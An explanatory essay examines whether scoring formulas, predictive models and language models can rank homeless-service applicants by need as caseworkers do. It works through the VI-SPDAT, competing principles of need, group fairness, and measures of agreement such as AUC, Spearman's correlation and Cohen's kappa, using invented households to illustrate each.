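# Can a machine judge who is most in need as a caseworker would, and what would show that it does?

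## What does it mean to say that a machine judges need as a caseworker does?

Many public services have fewer places than applicants, so somebody has to decide who comes first. A housing agency, for example, may have one vacant flat and forty people on its list. Traditionally, caseworkers have made this decision. They are front-line workers who assess people and decide, or help decide, what help they get. Machines now do part of this work. Some are questionnaires that add up to a score, some are statistical models fitted to past records, and the newest are language models, AI systems that read and write ordinary text. Saying that one of them judges need "as a caseworker does" can mean several things, and each requires different evidence.

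Homeless services in the United States have to ration housing tightly. Nearly 700,000 people there are homeless, Ludden (2026) reported in *Homelessness in the U.S. saw its largest drop*. According to federal data cited in *CEO Corner* (2026), a column by the advocacy group National Alliance to End Homelessness, homeless programs have permanent housing units for only 9.5% of the people who need them. Los Angeles had more than 75,000 homeless people in January 2024 and 22,266 permanent units, most of which already had tenants, according to *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues, 2025).

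### The worker at the desk

*Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), by the political scientist Michael Lipsky, is the best-known account of this kind of work. Lipsky used the term for schools, police and welfare departments, lower courts and other agencies whose workers deal directly with the public. These workers have, in his words, "wide discretion over the dispensation of benefits or the allocation of public sanctions". Discretion is the room a worker has to depart from a rule or score in an individual case. Lipsky argued that workers with this much discretion in effect make policy. A legislature may write that housing should go to the neediest, but who counts as neediest depends on many small decisions by individual workers.

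In Lipsky's account, these workers have huge caseloads, unclear goals and too little to give out. They are supposed to treat each person as an individual case, but their working conditions make that impossible, so they ration, screen for the qualities their organization favors, rubber-stamp applications and fall back on routine. This complicates any comparison with a machine, because a recorded decision may come from a close look at someone's life or from a shortcut, and the record will often look the same either way. A machine that reproduces the recorded decisions will therefore also copy the shortcuts.

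### Coordinated entry

American homeless services organize the decision through coordinated entry. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) requires it of every Continuum of Care, the local group of charities, public bodies and others that runs an area's response to homelessness. Under HUD's federal regulation, *Continuum of Care Program* (2019), the system must cover the whole area, be easy to reach and include a comprehensive, standardized assessment tool. Before such systems existed, services often went to whoever came first.

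*A Human-Centered Review of Algorithms in Homelessness Research* (Moon and Guha, 2024) describes four parts of coordinated entry: access, assessment, prioritization, and matching or referral. *Continuum of Care Coordinated Entry*, from the Louisiana Housing Corporation, a state agency, gives more detail. A person calls a hotline, walks into an office or meets an outreach worker. Staff then assess the person's needs, preferences and vulnerability, often in several rounds and with more than one worker. The results help determine the person's priority, and when a suitable place becomes available, staff refer someone to it according to the community's written guidelines. Housing projects with federal Continuum of Care money must take their referrals only from this process, so it is hard for a person with low priority to get into one another way.

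Johnston and colleagues describe how Los Angeles used to have a few "matchers" in each of eight regions. A matcher considered the applicant's questionnaire score, information from the caseworker and any restrictions on the vacant unit, such as being open only to veterans. The outcome therefore already reflected both a score and a human decision. In July 2024 the area's homeless authority took over matching for permanent supportive housing, which is long-term housing with services for people with a disability.

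The order of priority is a policy, and it changes. In its *Notice on Prioritizing Persons Experiencing Chronic Homelessness* (2016), HUD urged communities to give supportive housing first to the people with the longest histories of homelessness and the most severe service needs. It complained that many providers still served people in order of arrival or picked those most likely to succeed. HUD dropped the recommendation in November 2025 with its *Withdrawal of Notice on Prioritizing Persons Experiencing Chronic Homelessness* (2025). According to HUD guidance of June 2026, which San Diego's Regional Task Force on Homelessness circulated as *New HUD Guidance* (2026), coordinated entry remains in force, and communities may now set priorities to suit local needs. A model fitted to placements from the years when a community followed the 2016 order will keep applying that order after the community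 has chosen another.

### Three kinds of machine procedure

A points formula assigns points to each answer on a fixed questionnaire and adds them up to get a priority score. Los Angeles has used one called the VI-SPDAT, which scores applicants from 0 to 17 based on their own answers. Most of the human judgement comes beforehand, when designers choose the questions and decide how many points each answer earns. Some comes in during the interview, because people may tell a worker they trust things about drug use or violence that they would not tell a stranger. More comes in afterwards if the person matching applicants to housing may consider more than the score. Adding up the points involves no judgement, so two people who give the same answers get the same score.

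A predictive model is a statistical model fitted to past records to estimate an outcome or a decision. Moon and Guha reviewed 57 papers on algorithms for homelessness and found that 25 of the 58 models described used logistic regression. In that method, each recorded fact has a weight, the weighted facts add up to a total z, and the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns the total into a probability. Suppose a model starts at −2 and adds 1.5 for sleeping outdoors and 0.5 for each emergency room visit in the past year. A person who sleeps outdoors and visited once has a total of 0 and a probability of 0.50. A second visit raises the total to 0.5 and the probability to 0.62. This looks much like a points formula, except that a computer found the weights by searching for the ones that best fit what happened to earlier applicants.

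People still choose the facts a model uses and the target it estimates. The target matters most for the comparison with caseworkers. A model can estimate an outcome, such as whether a person will be back in a shelter within a year, or a decision, such as whether a caseworker would offer this person a place. Only a decision model has human judgement as its target. An outcome model could forecast accurately and still rank people in a way that no caseworker would accept. At the time of Moon and Guha's review, London, Ontario, used an outcome model that estimated a person's chance of becoming chronically homeless, while Toronto used a triage questionnaire.

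Some models also recommend who should get which type of help. Johnston and colleagues showed 13 Los Angeles policymakers a system that estimates how each person would fare with each type. It then assigns people to one of three queues (services only, short-term help with rent, or permanent supportive housing) so that as many as possible leave homelessness. Each queue is first come, first served. Because the system does not rank people by need, it would be odd to fault it for not imitating a caseworker who does.

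Developers train a language model on a very large body of writing and then usually adjust it with people's ratings of its answers. A user can give it two case descriptions and ask which family should have the place, and it returns a choice, a score or a ranked list, with reasons if the user asks for them. Nobody sets a weight for each fact. Human judgement enters through the training text, the ratings and the wording of the request. It also enters through the case notes, because the caseworker who wrote them chose what to record. The reasons the model gives are also generated text, and they may not describe what produced the choice.

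These procedures usually inform a person's decision. Jurisdictions across the US have adopted algorithmic prioritization for housing, and *Algorithmic prioritization systems for homeless services must have human oversight* (Soonavala and Tracey, 2025) calls for closer study of how front-line workers use it. The final placement may therefore match a caseworker's judgement better or worse than the machine's output does.

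### Decisions, reasons and competence

Someone who says that a machine "encodes human judgement" could be making any of three claims. The weakest, matching decisions, is that the machine gives the same answers as caseworkers on cases like those already seen. A stronger claim, matching reasons, is that the same considerations influence the machine's answers and the caseworkers', in the same direction and to a similar degree. The strongest, matching competence, is that the machine also handles new and unusual cases as a good caseworker would.

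A machine can match decisions without matching reasons. Take two invented applicants for one flat.

Maria sleeps in her car. She has diabetes and nowhere cold to keep her insulin, and she went to the emergency room five times last year. James sleeps in a shelter. He is in good health and went to the emergency room once, with a sprained ankle. A caseworker with one flat to give chooses Maria because her insulin keeps spoiling. A predictive model also puts Maria first, but only the number of emergency visits affects its ranking.

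The caseworker and the model agree on this pair. They might agree on nearly all of several hundred past cases, since people with dangerous illnesses tend to end up in emergency rooms. But if a free clinic opened near the street where Maria parks and its nurses treated her there, her record for the year would show no emergency visits. Her insulin would still spoil, so the caseworker would still put her first, but the model would now put James first.

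Changing one fact while keeping the rest of the case the same exposed the problem. Reading through the model's inputs would not have, because emergency visits are reasonable to count, and HUD's 2016 notice listed heavy use of emergency rooms among the signs of severe need. The words "to a similar degree" also matter, because a model that gave some weight to the spoiled insulin, but less than to two extra emergency visits, would still have the caseworker's considerations in the wrong proportion.

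Matching a caseworker's competence requires still more. Suppose a third applicant, Peter, is 52 and has always lived with his mother, who handled the money and the cooking and has just died. He has never slept rough, been arrested or gone to an emergency room, so he truthfully answers no to every question about risk. A good caseworker would probably ask how he is going to manage next month. A points formula without a question about this gives him a low score, and a predictive model has few or no earlier cases like his to draw on. Moon and Guha raise a related worry that the most common family of models in their review follows average patterns and can therefore misjudge anyone who departs from them. Their example is of the opposite error, in which a model may rate a person with a history of substance abuse as high risk although that person is strongly determined to live independently.

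The word "good" also changes what counts as evidence. A researcher needs only a record of caseworkers' decisions to test whether a machine matches them. Testing competence requires someone to say which caseworkers are good, or what a good one would have done for Peter, and caseworkers themselves may disagree.

### Two measures of agreement

Studies that compare a machine's ranking with human decisions often use two measures. The AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that the machine ranks a randomly chosen person who got the help above a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings of the same people agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, with 0 for no relation.

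Suppose a machine scores five invented households, A to E. Two flats are free, and the caseworker gives them to A and D. When asked to rank all five households, the caseworker puts them in the order A, D, B, C, E.

| Household | Machine's score | Housed by caseworker | Machine's rank | Caseworker's rank | Difference | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
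| B | 7 | no | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| C | 6 | no | 3 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| D | 4 | yes | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| E | 2 | no | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

For the AUC, pair each housed household with each household that went without. Two times three makes six pairs. A outscores B, C and E, which gives three pairs in the right order. D outscores E but falls below B and C, which adds one more. The AUC is 4/6, or about 0.67. (A tie would count as half.)

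The usual rank correlation is Spearman's. When there are no ties, it equals 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)), where S is the sum of the squared differences in rank and n is the number of households. Here S is 6 and n is 5, so the correlation is 1 − 36/120, or 0.7.

The two results look alike, but they are on different scales. An AUC of 0.67 is only a third of the way from chance to perfect. It is also weak evidence with so few households, because a caseworker who picked the two names at random would reach 0.67 or better four times in ten. Unlike the rank correlation, the AUC ignores the order among the households that got a flat and among those that did not. Both numbers directly measure only how well the machine's decisions match the caseworker's. They would be the same whether the machine ranked A first for the caseworker's reason or for a different one.

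Easy cases raise both numbers. If we add five households that score below 2, that the caseworker does not house, and that the caseworker and the machine both rank at the bottom in the same order, the machine puts 14 of 16 pairs in the right order. The AUC rises to 0.875, and Spearman's correlation rises to 1 − 36/990, or about 0.96. But the machine has not improved. If it filled the two flats from the top of its list, it would still house A and B and leave out D, whom the caseworker ranked second.

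## What does "most in need" mean, and is there one right ranking?

Two caseworkers can agree on every fact about two households and still disagree about which is more in need. One may mean the household that is suffering more tonight, and the other may mean the household that a place in housing would help more. The four invented households below are competing for one place in intensive housing, which comes with long-term support. Suppose everyone accepts the figures.

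| Household | Sleeps now | Chance of returning to homelessness after a shelter stay | Chance after intensive housing | Reduction | Time on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | In a shelter | 80% | 75% | 5 points | 4 months |
| B | In a shelter | 50% | 20% | 30 points | 2 months |
| C | In a car | 60% | 45% | 15 points | 1 month |
| D | On a relative's sofa | 30% | 15% | 15 points | 26 months |

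A faces the greatest risk, B would gain most from the place, C is worst off now, and D has waited longest. A service that puts vulnerability first would choose A or C, depending on whether it takes "vulnerable" to mean at greatest risk or worst off. A service that puts benefit first would choose B, and one that goes by waiting time would choose D without having to measure need.

If only A and B are considered, giving the place to A leads to an expected 1.25 returns to homelessness between the two households (0.75 + 0.50). Giving it to B leads to 1.00 (0.80 + 0.20). Over a hundred such choices, benefit-first would lead to 25 fewer returns.

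That is a strong argument for B, but it treats every return to homelessness as equally bad. If someone in household A has heart failure, another spell on the street could kill them. If a return would be more than six times as bad for A as for B, A's 5 points outweigh B's 30. The answer also depends on which benefit the service counts. A might spend a safe year in the housing before becoming homeless again, and the table doesn't count that year.

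### Need, and who gets to define it

In *Claims of Need* (1985), the philosopher David Wiggins distinguished two senses of "need." People can need something for a purpose, as a traveler needs a ticket to board a train. They need it absolutely if they will be harmed without it no matter how their circumstances might realistically and acceptably change. Wiggins added that needs differ in how grave the harm would be, how soon it would come, and whether something else could prevent it. Maria, the invented applicant whose insulin spoils in her car, has a grave and urgent need for cold storage. A refrigerator at a day center might meet that need, but she would still need somewhere to live.

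This definition does not settle the choice between A and B. Household A will probably come to harm with or without the place. One could conclude that A has the greater need, or that A needs something other than this program.

Public institutions have answered the question in different ways. *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Das, 2021) draws on the work of Jon Elster, a political theorist who examined how institutions share out scarce goods in *Local Justice* (1992). Three of the principles Das describes concern a person's welfare. An institution can choose whoever is worst off before receiving the good, whoever will be best off afterwards, or whoever will improve most. American homeless services mostly follow the first principle. Some selective public schools follow the second by admitting children who are already gifted, though the schools may add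 little to what those children achieve. Hospitals that run out of intensive care beds tend to follow the third, passing over patients who will recover anyway and those whom treatment cannot save. In the table, an institution following the second principle would choose D, which has the lowest chance of returning after intensive housing.

Elster called this justice "local" because a principle that suits one service may not suit another. A service might knowingly accept worse overall results. According to Das, transplant systems commonly favor sicker patients even where operating earlier on healthier ones might do more good in total. Favoring the healthier patients would leave people feeling that society could abandon them when they became very ill.

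A ranking can also follow a principle that nobody openly adopted. In the 1960s a committee in Seattle chose which patients would get dialysis, and as Das recounts, it relied heavily on social worth and economic status. The committee members knew the cases, but few people would now want a machine to reproduce their judgements.

### What people choose when nobody gives them a principle

Kube, Das and colleagues tested which principle ordinary people apply in *Just Resource Allocation* (2022). They recruited 458 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and showed them ten pairs of household profiles drawn from St. Louis homeless services, with facts such as income, household size and disability. From each pair, participants chose one household for transitional housing, which lasts longer and offers more support than the emergency shelter the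 other household would get. Half of the participants also saw a statistical model's rating of each household's chance of needing services again within two years, given as low, medium or high for each type of help.

A later task showed participants only the predictions. Of the 179 who had no instructions about whom to favor, 94 consistently chose the household with the better predicted outcome and 67 consistently chose the more vulnerable one. The other 18 fit neither pattern. Choosing the better predicted outcome is close to benefit-first but not identical, because the three coarse ratings made it hard to tell the household that would end up best off from the one that would gain most.

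This split did not appear in the earlier ten pairs, which people judged without predictions. In those pairs, the people who later favored outcomes chose the better-outcome household 4.1 times out of ten on average, and those who later favored vulnerability chose it 4.4 times. With predictions, the averages were 6.8 and 2.7. The two groups apparently acted on different principles once the predictions gave them the information they needed to do so.

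Predictions may also have changed which principle people held. Among participants who had seen none before the last task, 23 favored vulnerability and 12 favored outcomes. Among those who had seen some, 44 favored vulnerability and 82 favored outcomes. Kube and colleagues suggest that roughly a third of people always favor vulnerability, a third always favor outcomes, and a third switch to outcomes once somebody draws their attention to them. The first group had only 35 people in it, so the exact shares are uncertain. The participants were also mostly white men with no particular training, and caseworkers might behave differently. But if caseworkers do respond in the same way, a service that shows them a machine's predictions will change the human judgement against which it wants to test the machine. (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, later gave the same ten pairs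 to language models.)

### What Indonesian villagers meant by "poor"

The participants in St. Louis's imaginary housing office did not know the households, whereas Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012), in *Targeting the Poor*, studied people ranking their own neighbors. They ran a randomized trial in 640 Indonesian communities to find out how best to choose poor households for a small cash payment. In some communities, surveyors recorded each household's assets and other visible characteristics, and a formula used these to predict its consumption per person. In others, residents met and ranked every household from richest to poorest. A third group of communities combined the two methods.

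The researchers had separately surveyed households' consumption and counted a household as poor if it consumed less than the equivalent of two dollars per person a day. By this standard, the formula misclassified about 30% of households and the villagers about 33%. The difference was too small to have much effect on poverty in a typical program. But residents were more satisfied where the villagers had done the ranking.

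The villagers' extra errors seemed to come from a different idea of poverty. Their rankings matched households' ratings of their own position better than the formula's did, and they appeared to consider what a household could earn as well as what it consumed. The researchers also tested whether local leaders had steered help towards friends and relatives. They invited only leaders to a random selection of the meetings and found no sign of favouritism.

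So some of the villagers' "errors" came from judging need by something other than consumption. The formula also had an advantage, because it was designed to predict consumption and the researchers graded both methods on consumption. If they had used households' own sense of how poor they were, the villagers would have done better. Which method did better therefore depends on how need is measured, and a government may have good reasons to measure it by consumption.

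People do not always prefer their neighbors' judgement either. *Efficiency, Legitimacy, and Impacts of Targeting Methods* (Premand and Schnitzer, 2021) compared community selection in Niger with an asset-based formula and a second formula meant to find households short of food. The asset-based formula was best at finding households with low consumption, but the three methods did about equally well on other measures of welfare. Residents accepted all three but slightly preferred the formulas. The satisfaction found in Indonesia may therefore depend partly on how much people trust those who do the ranking.

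### How the VI-SPDAT defines need

Whoever writes a points formula has to choose one meaning of "most in need" in advance. The VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool), made by the consulting firm OrgCode and the nonprofit Community Solutions, became the best-known example in American homeless services. Its form for single adults, *Vulnerability Index* (2015), usually takes less than seven minutes, and the interviewer needs no special training. The 17 points come from five parts.

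| Part of the form | Points | What earns a point |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 1 | Being 60 or older |
| Housing history | 2 | Sleeping somewhere other than a shelter or similar program; being homeless for a year or more without a break, or at least four times in three years |
| Risks | 4 | Four or more contacts with emergency services, hospitals or police in six months; violence or self-harm; legal trouble; exploitation or risky activities |
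| Daily life | 4 | Debts or no income; no fulfilling activities; trouble with basic self-care; homelessness caused by a broken or abusive relationship |
| Wellness | 6 | Physical health; substance use; mental health; all three of these together; problems with medication; homelessness caused by abuse or trauma |

People who score 0 to 3 get a recommendation of no housing help. Those who score 4 to 7 get an assessment for rapid re-housing, which is short-term help with rent, and those who score 8 or more get an assessment for permanent supportive housing.

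Under these rules, Maria gets one point for sleeping in her car, another if at least four of her five emergency room visits were in the past six months, and a third if she goes without insulin when it spoils. Her diabetes alone earns no points, because the question about chronic illness lists only the liver, kidneys, stomach, lungs and heart. If she gets those three points and no others, she scores 3, and the recommendation is no housing help. A sixty-year-old in better health could easily score higher.

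Every point counts the same, so turning 60 adds as much as being beaten up. Four hospital visits count as much as forty. Someone with physical, mental and substance use problems gets a fourth point for having all three, which reflects a view that the combination is worse than the three problems added together. These are judgements about need, and a caseworker might weigh any of them differently.

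The form also combines several meanings of need. OrgCode and Community Solutions wrote that it covers both current vulnerability and future housing stability, so the total adds how badly off people are now to how likely they are to lose a home later. Two people may both score 9 for entirely different reasons. The score bands then use the same total to suggest what kind of help would benefit each person, which is a separate question.

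The meaning of "most in need" also changed between editions. The 2015 revision removed the interviewer's own observations so that workers could use the same form in person and by telephone. In the Canadian version, OrgCode and Community Solutions asked how often people had been homeless in the past year, while the American form asks about the past three years. Version 3, OrgCode's *Vulnerability Index* (2020), opens with seven questions about daily necessities, such as food, water, a toilet and a safe place to sleep. Lacking any one of them earns a point. A person's priority could therefore change because their community adopted a different edition.

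### Why it fell from favor

Brown, Cummings and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability and Validity of the Vulnerability Index*, examined the tool's scores from everyday use. They reported weaknesses in reliability, meaning how far repeated judgements of the same case agree, and found that higher scores did not predict who would return to homeless services. However, a brief by the National Alliance to End Homelessness (2022) cites a study in which the youth version did predict returns to homelessness. The brief also cites at least three studies that found racial disparities, and evidence that answers may vary with the interviewer.

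Debra Gatlin, who helps clients of the Los Angeles County mental health department find housing, saw how large that variation can be. Stern (2024) reported in *LA thinks AI could help decide which homeless people get scarce housing* that one of her clients had scored 6 in the past. After Gatlin put him at ease, he told her about military service and other things he had kept back, and his score rose to 16. The change moved him from below the county's threshold of 8 to nearly the top of the scale, although his circumstances may not have changed. One case cannot show how common this is.

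OrgCode called for an end to the VI-SPDAT in December 2020, in *The Time Seems Right*. In a later message, it agreed with critics that the tool was not designed with racial or gender equity in mind, but said that whenever it had tried to include race or gender among the criteria, it was advised that doing so would break fair housing law. It rejected other criticisms, saying that the tool was meant for a quick first sorting before a full assessment, and that communities had used the score to make the decision itself. That is a fair reply to anyone who blames the form for every bad placement, but it doesn't do much to address the racial disparities, because a biased first sorting also affects who gets the full assessment. Communities have been slow to replace the tool. The Ohio Balance of State Continuum of Care was still preparing to switch to a new one in May 2025 (*Common Assessment Tool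 Transition Announcement*, 2025).

### Los Angeles chooses a new definition

Los Angeles revised its version in a three-year project involving researchers, service providers and people who had been homeless. They had to decide what the new score should measure. Stern reports that Reba Stevens, an advocate who had been homeless for 21 years, argued for helping people early. She said she would have scored much lower at 19 than at 40, but help at 19 might have spared her two decades of suffering. Eric Rice, a social work professor who helped lead the project, compared the choice to that of an emergency room, which must treat severed arteries before sprained ankles. But he conceded that in homelessness the less serious cases eventually become serious ones.

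The other board members sympathized with Stevens but concluded that federal rules required them to put the most vulnerable first. HUD's guidance of June 2026 now leaves communities more room to decide whom to put first.

The board and the researchers then had to define vulnerability in a way that county records could measure. *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* (2023), from the USC Center for AI in Society, counts a person as vulnerable if at least one of five things happened within two years of the assessment: an emergency or inpatient visit to a county health facility, a mental health crisis episode, a jail booking or probation, a diagnosis of a substance use disorder, or death. The researchers applied this definition to 71,747 past assessments of 54,543 people. The VI-SPDAT's AUC was 0.54, barely better than guessing. Among people who later had one of these "adverse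 events", the VI-SPDAT also gave lower scores to Black and Latino people than to white people.

To measure the racial gap, the researchers took everyone who did have an adverse event and subtracted the probability that the tool had given each of them from 1. The average of the results shows how far the tool underestimated a group. If two such people had predicted probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, for example, the average would be 0.4. Under the old scoring, the figure for Black people was 5.9% worse than for white people, and for Latino people it was 3.2% worse. A new scoring reduced the gaps to 0.7% and 0.2%. It used 19 questions instead of 35 and raised the accuracy measure by 11%. (If that is a relative increase in the AUC, the new figure is about 0.60, which is still low.)

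These are improvements only by the project's definition of vulnerability, which counts one jail booking as much as a death. Someone who suffers a great deal without ever reaching a county hospital, clinic or jail does not count as vulnerable. If police book Black people more readily than white people in the same situation, the records will make Black people look more vulnerable for reasons that have little to do with their health or safety. The same problem arises when hospitals use health costs as a stand-in for need.

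Los Angeles also dropped the old form's question about whether people had planned activities that made them happy and fulfilled, because the answers did not help to predict adverse events, according to Stern. That is a poor reason for anyone who thinks need includes how bad a person's life is now. When the community members saw an early draft, they similarly found the statistically chosen list of questions too short and missing some important subjects, so the researchers put questions back. The USC Center for AI in Society also warned against assuming that adverse events are the right definition of need for families or young people.

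### Fairness between groups

Even a service that has defined need must decide how its choices should affect different groups. Johnston and colleagues presented Los Angeles policymakers with two standards, one requiring that racial groups receive housing at the same rate and the other that they leave homelessness at the same rate. Earlier research had found that a policy is very unlikely to achieve both. In *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation*, Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues (2022) found more generally that many reasonable definitions of an equitable outcome conflict when help is scarce.

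A service may also decide against a strict ranking. In *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, Moon and Guha (2026) compared ranking with a system that reserves a share of places for each category of applicant. Suppose 40 applicants are in a high-need category and 60 in a lower one. With 50 places, a strict ranking houses all 40 high-need applicants and leaves 10 places for the other 60, so the high-need applicants' chances are six times as good. With 42 places, only 2 are left for the other 60, and the high-need applicants' chances are thirty times as good. If the service instead reserves 60% of places for high-need applicants, their chances are 2.25 times as good in both cases, but some of them go without a place while lower-need applicants get one. Moon and Guha show that under strict ranking, gaps between social groups can grow without limit as places become scarcer.

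### Matching whose judgement?

Disagreement about principles limits how well any machine can match human decisions. Using exact predicted probabilities for St. Louis households, Kube and colleagues found that the vulnerability and outcome styles led to different choices in 33.5% of randomly drawn pairs and 63.1% of groups of five.

If half of a service's caseworkers followed one style perfectly and half followed the other, and chance decided who handled each pair, a machine could agree with them at most about 83% of the time. It could match every decision on the 66.5% of pairs where the styles agree, but only half of the decisions on the rest. A machine that always put vulnerability first would reach 83%, and so would one that always put outcomes first, although the two would house different people in a third of cases. The service therefore couldn't tell from the agreement rate which of the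 two it had bought. It would first have to state what it means by need, and then compare the machine with caseworkers who apply that meaning.

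## How do caseworkers judge need, and how far do they agree?

Even after a service has defined need, somebody has to assess each person against that definition, often in a short conversation on a busy day. The political theorist Bernardo Zacka described this kind of work in *When the State Meets the Street* (2017). He spent eight months as a volunteer receptionist at an antipoverty agency in the northeastern United States, where case managers helped people apply for food stamps, public housing and heating assistance.

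On Zacka's first morning as a receptionist, the agency had just stopped seeing people without appointments because its case managers were fully booked, so he turned away one person after another. In the early afternoon, a case manager whose client had not shown up told him to send her anyone he thought needed to see someone. A person who came in at two with the same problem as someone he had turned away at ten might therefore get help if he thought the problem was serious, and a record of who got help that day would not explain the difference.

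### What caseworkers pay attention to

Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services*, interviewed 31 staff in Toronto's homeless services and observed 21 for about 60 hours. Someone looking for shelter may first give their details to a telephone hotline, and later to an outreach worker or a shelter. Staff update the record as the person tells them more. Many people hold things back because earlier workers treated them badly or the questions are long and intrusive. A worker therefore has to judge what someone is probably leaving out as well as what they say. Two workers who meet the same person a month apart may be judging from different information.

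Forms that rely on people's own answers can miss those who need help most. Moon and colleagues cite research that criticized the VI-SPDAT for this, because very vulnerable people cannot always speak up for themselves. A caseworker can see that a man who reports no health problems is struggling to stand, but the VI-SPDAT no longer has a place to record what the worker sees.

In a study by Karusala and colleagues that Moon and colleagues describe, workers who thought a score did not reflect a client's vulnerability sometimes assessed the client again to justify matching them to a particular service. The record would then show a high score followed by a placement, even though the worker's opinion had led to both. An outsider can't easily tell whether reassessing a client this way is a good thing. Debra Gatlin's client in Los Angeles, whose score rose from 6 to 16, may have told the truth the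 second time, but another worker might steer the answers towards a conclusion they had already reached.

All of this takes time, and so does paperwork. Moon and colleagues cite a finding by Pelle Tracey and Patricia Garcia, who study prioritization in homeless services, that recording data can take workers away from direct client care. *After automation* (Tracey and Garcia, 2024) describes homeless services as using algorithms to determine who is "most deserving" of scarce help. Being deserving is different from being in need, and a worker could easily confuse the two after a difficult interview.

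According to LSE Review of Books' *Book Review* (2018), Zacka argues that case managers get from these impressions to a priority by comparing a new case with familiar ones and looking for the differences that matter morally. A worker who once had a diabetic client end up in intensive care would probably take Maria's spoiled insulin very seriously, while a colleague who had read the same guidelines but lacked that experience might not.

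Workers also have different ideas of what the job is. Zacka's managers and colleagues expected him to be fair, responsive to people's needs, respectful and efficient, but he often couldn't be all of these at once. He argues that workers cope by concentrating on one part of the job. Some become indifferent and just keep cases moving, some focus on enforcing the rules, and some become caregivers who give priority to the client in front of them. Even skilled, dedicated workers can lose sight of the rest of the job this way.

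### Case conferences

Many communities combine several of these views in a case conference, a meeting where workers discuss whom to refer to housing. NW CoC's *Appendix D Case Conferencing Outline* (2023), for one local Continuum of Care, invites housing providers, case managers and street outreach staff. It also invites advocates for people on the list, especially where the VI-SPDAT score does not reflect a client's need.

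Each of them may know something different about the same person. If Maria's case came up, an outreach worker might know where she parks and that the ice in her cooler melts by noon. A nurse would know how dangerous it is to go without insulin. The housing provider might ask whether she has her documents and answers her phone, which can decide a case. At the conferences in Sonoma County, California, the group checks each proposed referral against the priority rules and what it knows about eligibility. If the housing provider then cannot reach the person or verify their eligibility, the case comes back to the group.

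In the Seattle area, most of this now happens online. According to KCRHA, the regional homelessness authority, assessors review the available units and nominate households that are prepared to complete an application, and a tie-breaking process settles the match. But readiness to apply is different from need, since the people in the worst condition may be the least able to complete an application.

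Case conferences can also be unfair to anyone whose worker is absent. HUD's *Qualitative Case Study of the Coordinated Entry for All System* reported that some providers and clients in King County, Washington, did not take part, and that people therefore saw the process as unfair or opaque. Some places hold no case conferences. Austin ECHO's *Best Practices Review Final Report* (2026) describes their absence in Santa Clara as a reasoned response to local conditions, not a failure to follow good practice.

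Most of what researchers know about how such groups decide comes from watching them. Møller (2021), in *Deliberation and Deliberative Organizational Routines in Frontline Decision-Making*, studied three Danish child welfare agencies and found that discussion sometimes informed one worker's decision and sometimes produced a collective one. Dall and Caswell (2017) examined 97 team meetings in social work and identified two patterns of negotiation, "expanding" and "postponing". The second suggests that a meeting need not end in a decision. *The performance and development of deliberative routines* traces how a team's way of deliberating changes over time, drawing on about 300 hours of observation in two Dutch child and family teams. So the "panel's judgement" that a machine would have to match may be one worker's decision after hearing advice, and the same team may later reach its decisions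 differently.

These studies describe how people reach a decision through discussion. To test whether panels are consistent, researchers would have to give the same cases to two panels that do not confer with each other. Most of the evidence on consistency comes from people judging alone.

### How to measure agreement

Suppose two caseworkers separately read the same 100 files and mark each one as a priority or not. The table shows invented results for two services, one with many places to offer and one with few.

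| | Many places | Few places |
|---|---|---|
| Both say priority | 40 | 2 |
| Only the first worker says priority | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second worker says priority | 10 | 10 |
| Neither says priority | 40 | 78 |
| Percentage agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 79% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.05 |

Percentage agreement is the share of files on which the workers gave the same answer. It is 80% in both services, but the workers would agree on some files even if they chose their answers at random. In the service with few places, each worker marks 12 files out of 100. Two people marking that many at random would both mark a given file 1.4% of the time (0.12 × 0.12) and both leave it unmarked 77.4% of the time (0.88 × 0.88), so they would agree on about 79% of the files.

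Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. *The Prevalence, Predictors, and Health Consequences of Disagreement in Reports* follows a common convention in which a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and anything higher is "substantial".

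Many researchers distrust kappa when one answer is rare. In a Dutch study by Vial, Assink and colleagues (2019), *Safety and Risk Assessment in Child Welfare*, raters agreed 94% of the time on one safety question, yet Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa, was only 0.02. Gwet's coefficient, which is less sensitive to rare answers, was 0.88. Vial and colleagues considered the low alpha misleading and used Gwet's coefficient for their main results.

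That makes sense for a safety checklist, but less so for rationing. In the service with few places, the two workers picked 22 people between them but agreed on only 2 of them. They also agreed on 78 refusals, many of which may have been easy. The kappa of 0.05 is worrying if the question is whether the same people would get the flats.

When caseworkers give scores instead of yes-or-no answers, researchers often measure agreement with the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the cases. The rest comes from differences between the judges and from other sources. An ICC of 1 means only the cases affect the scores, and 0 means the cases have no consistent effect.

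### How far people agree on the same case

The largest of these studies is from Switzerland. Gautschi (2022), in *(Dis)Agreement Among Professionals on Child Protection Assessments in Cases of Neglect*, asked 543 child protection professionals to read short descriptions of a single mother suspected of neglecting her toddler. The 54 versions varied seven facts about the case, and each professional rated about three. Agreement (ICC) was 0.32 on how much risk the child faced and 0.24 on whether to recommend placing the child outside the home. Both are poor by the usual standards, although Gautschi warns that those standards come from clinical testing and may not suit this task.

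The professionals agreed most when all the facts supported the same conclusion. In more severe cases, they tended to disagree more about the level of risk but less about whether to recommend removal. Apparently, they could agree on a recommendation even when they judged the risk differently.

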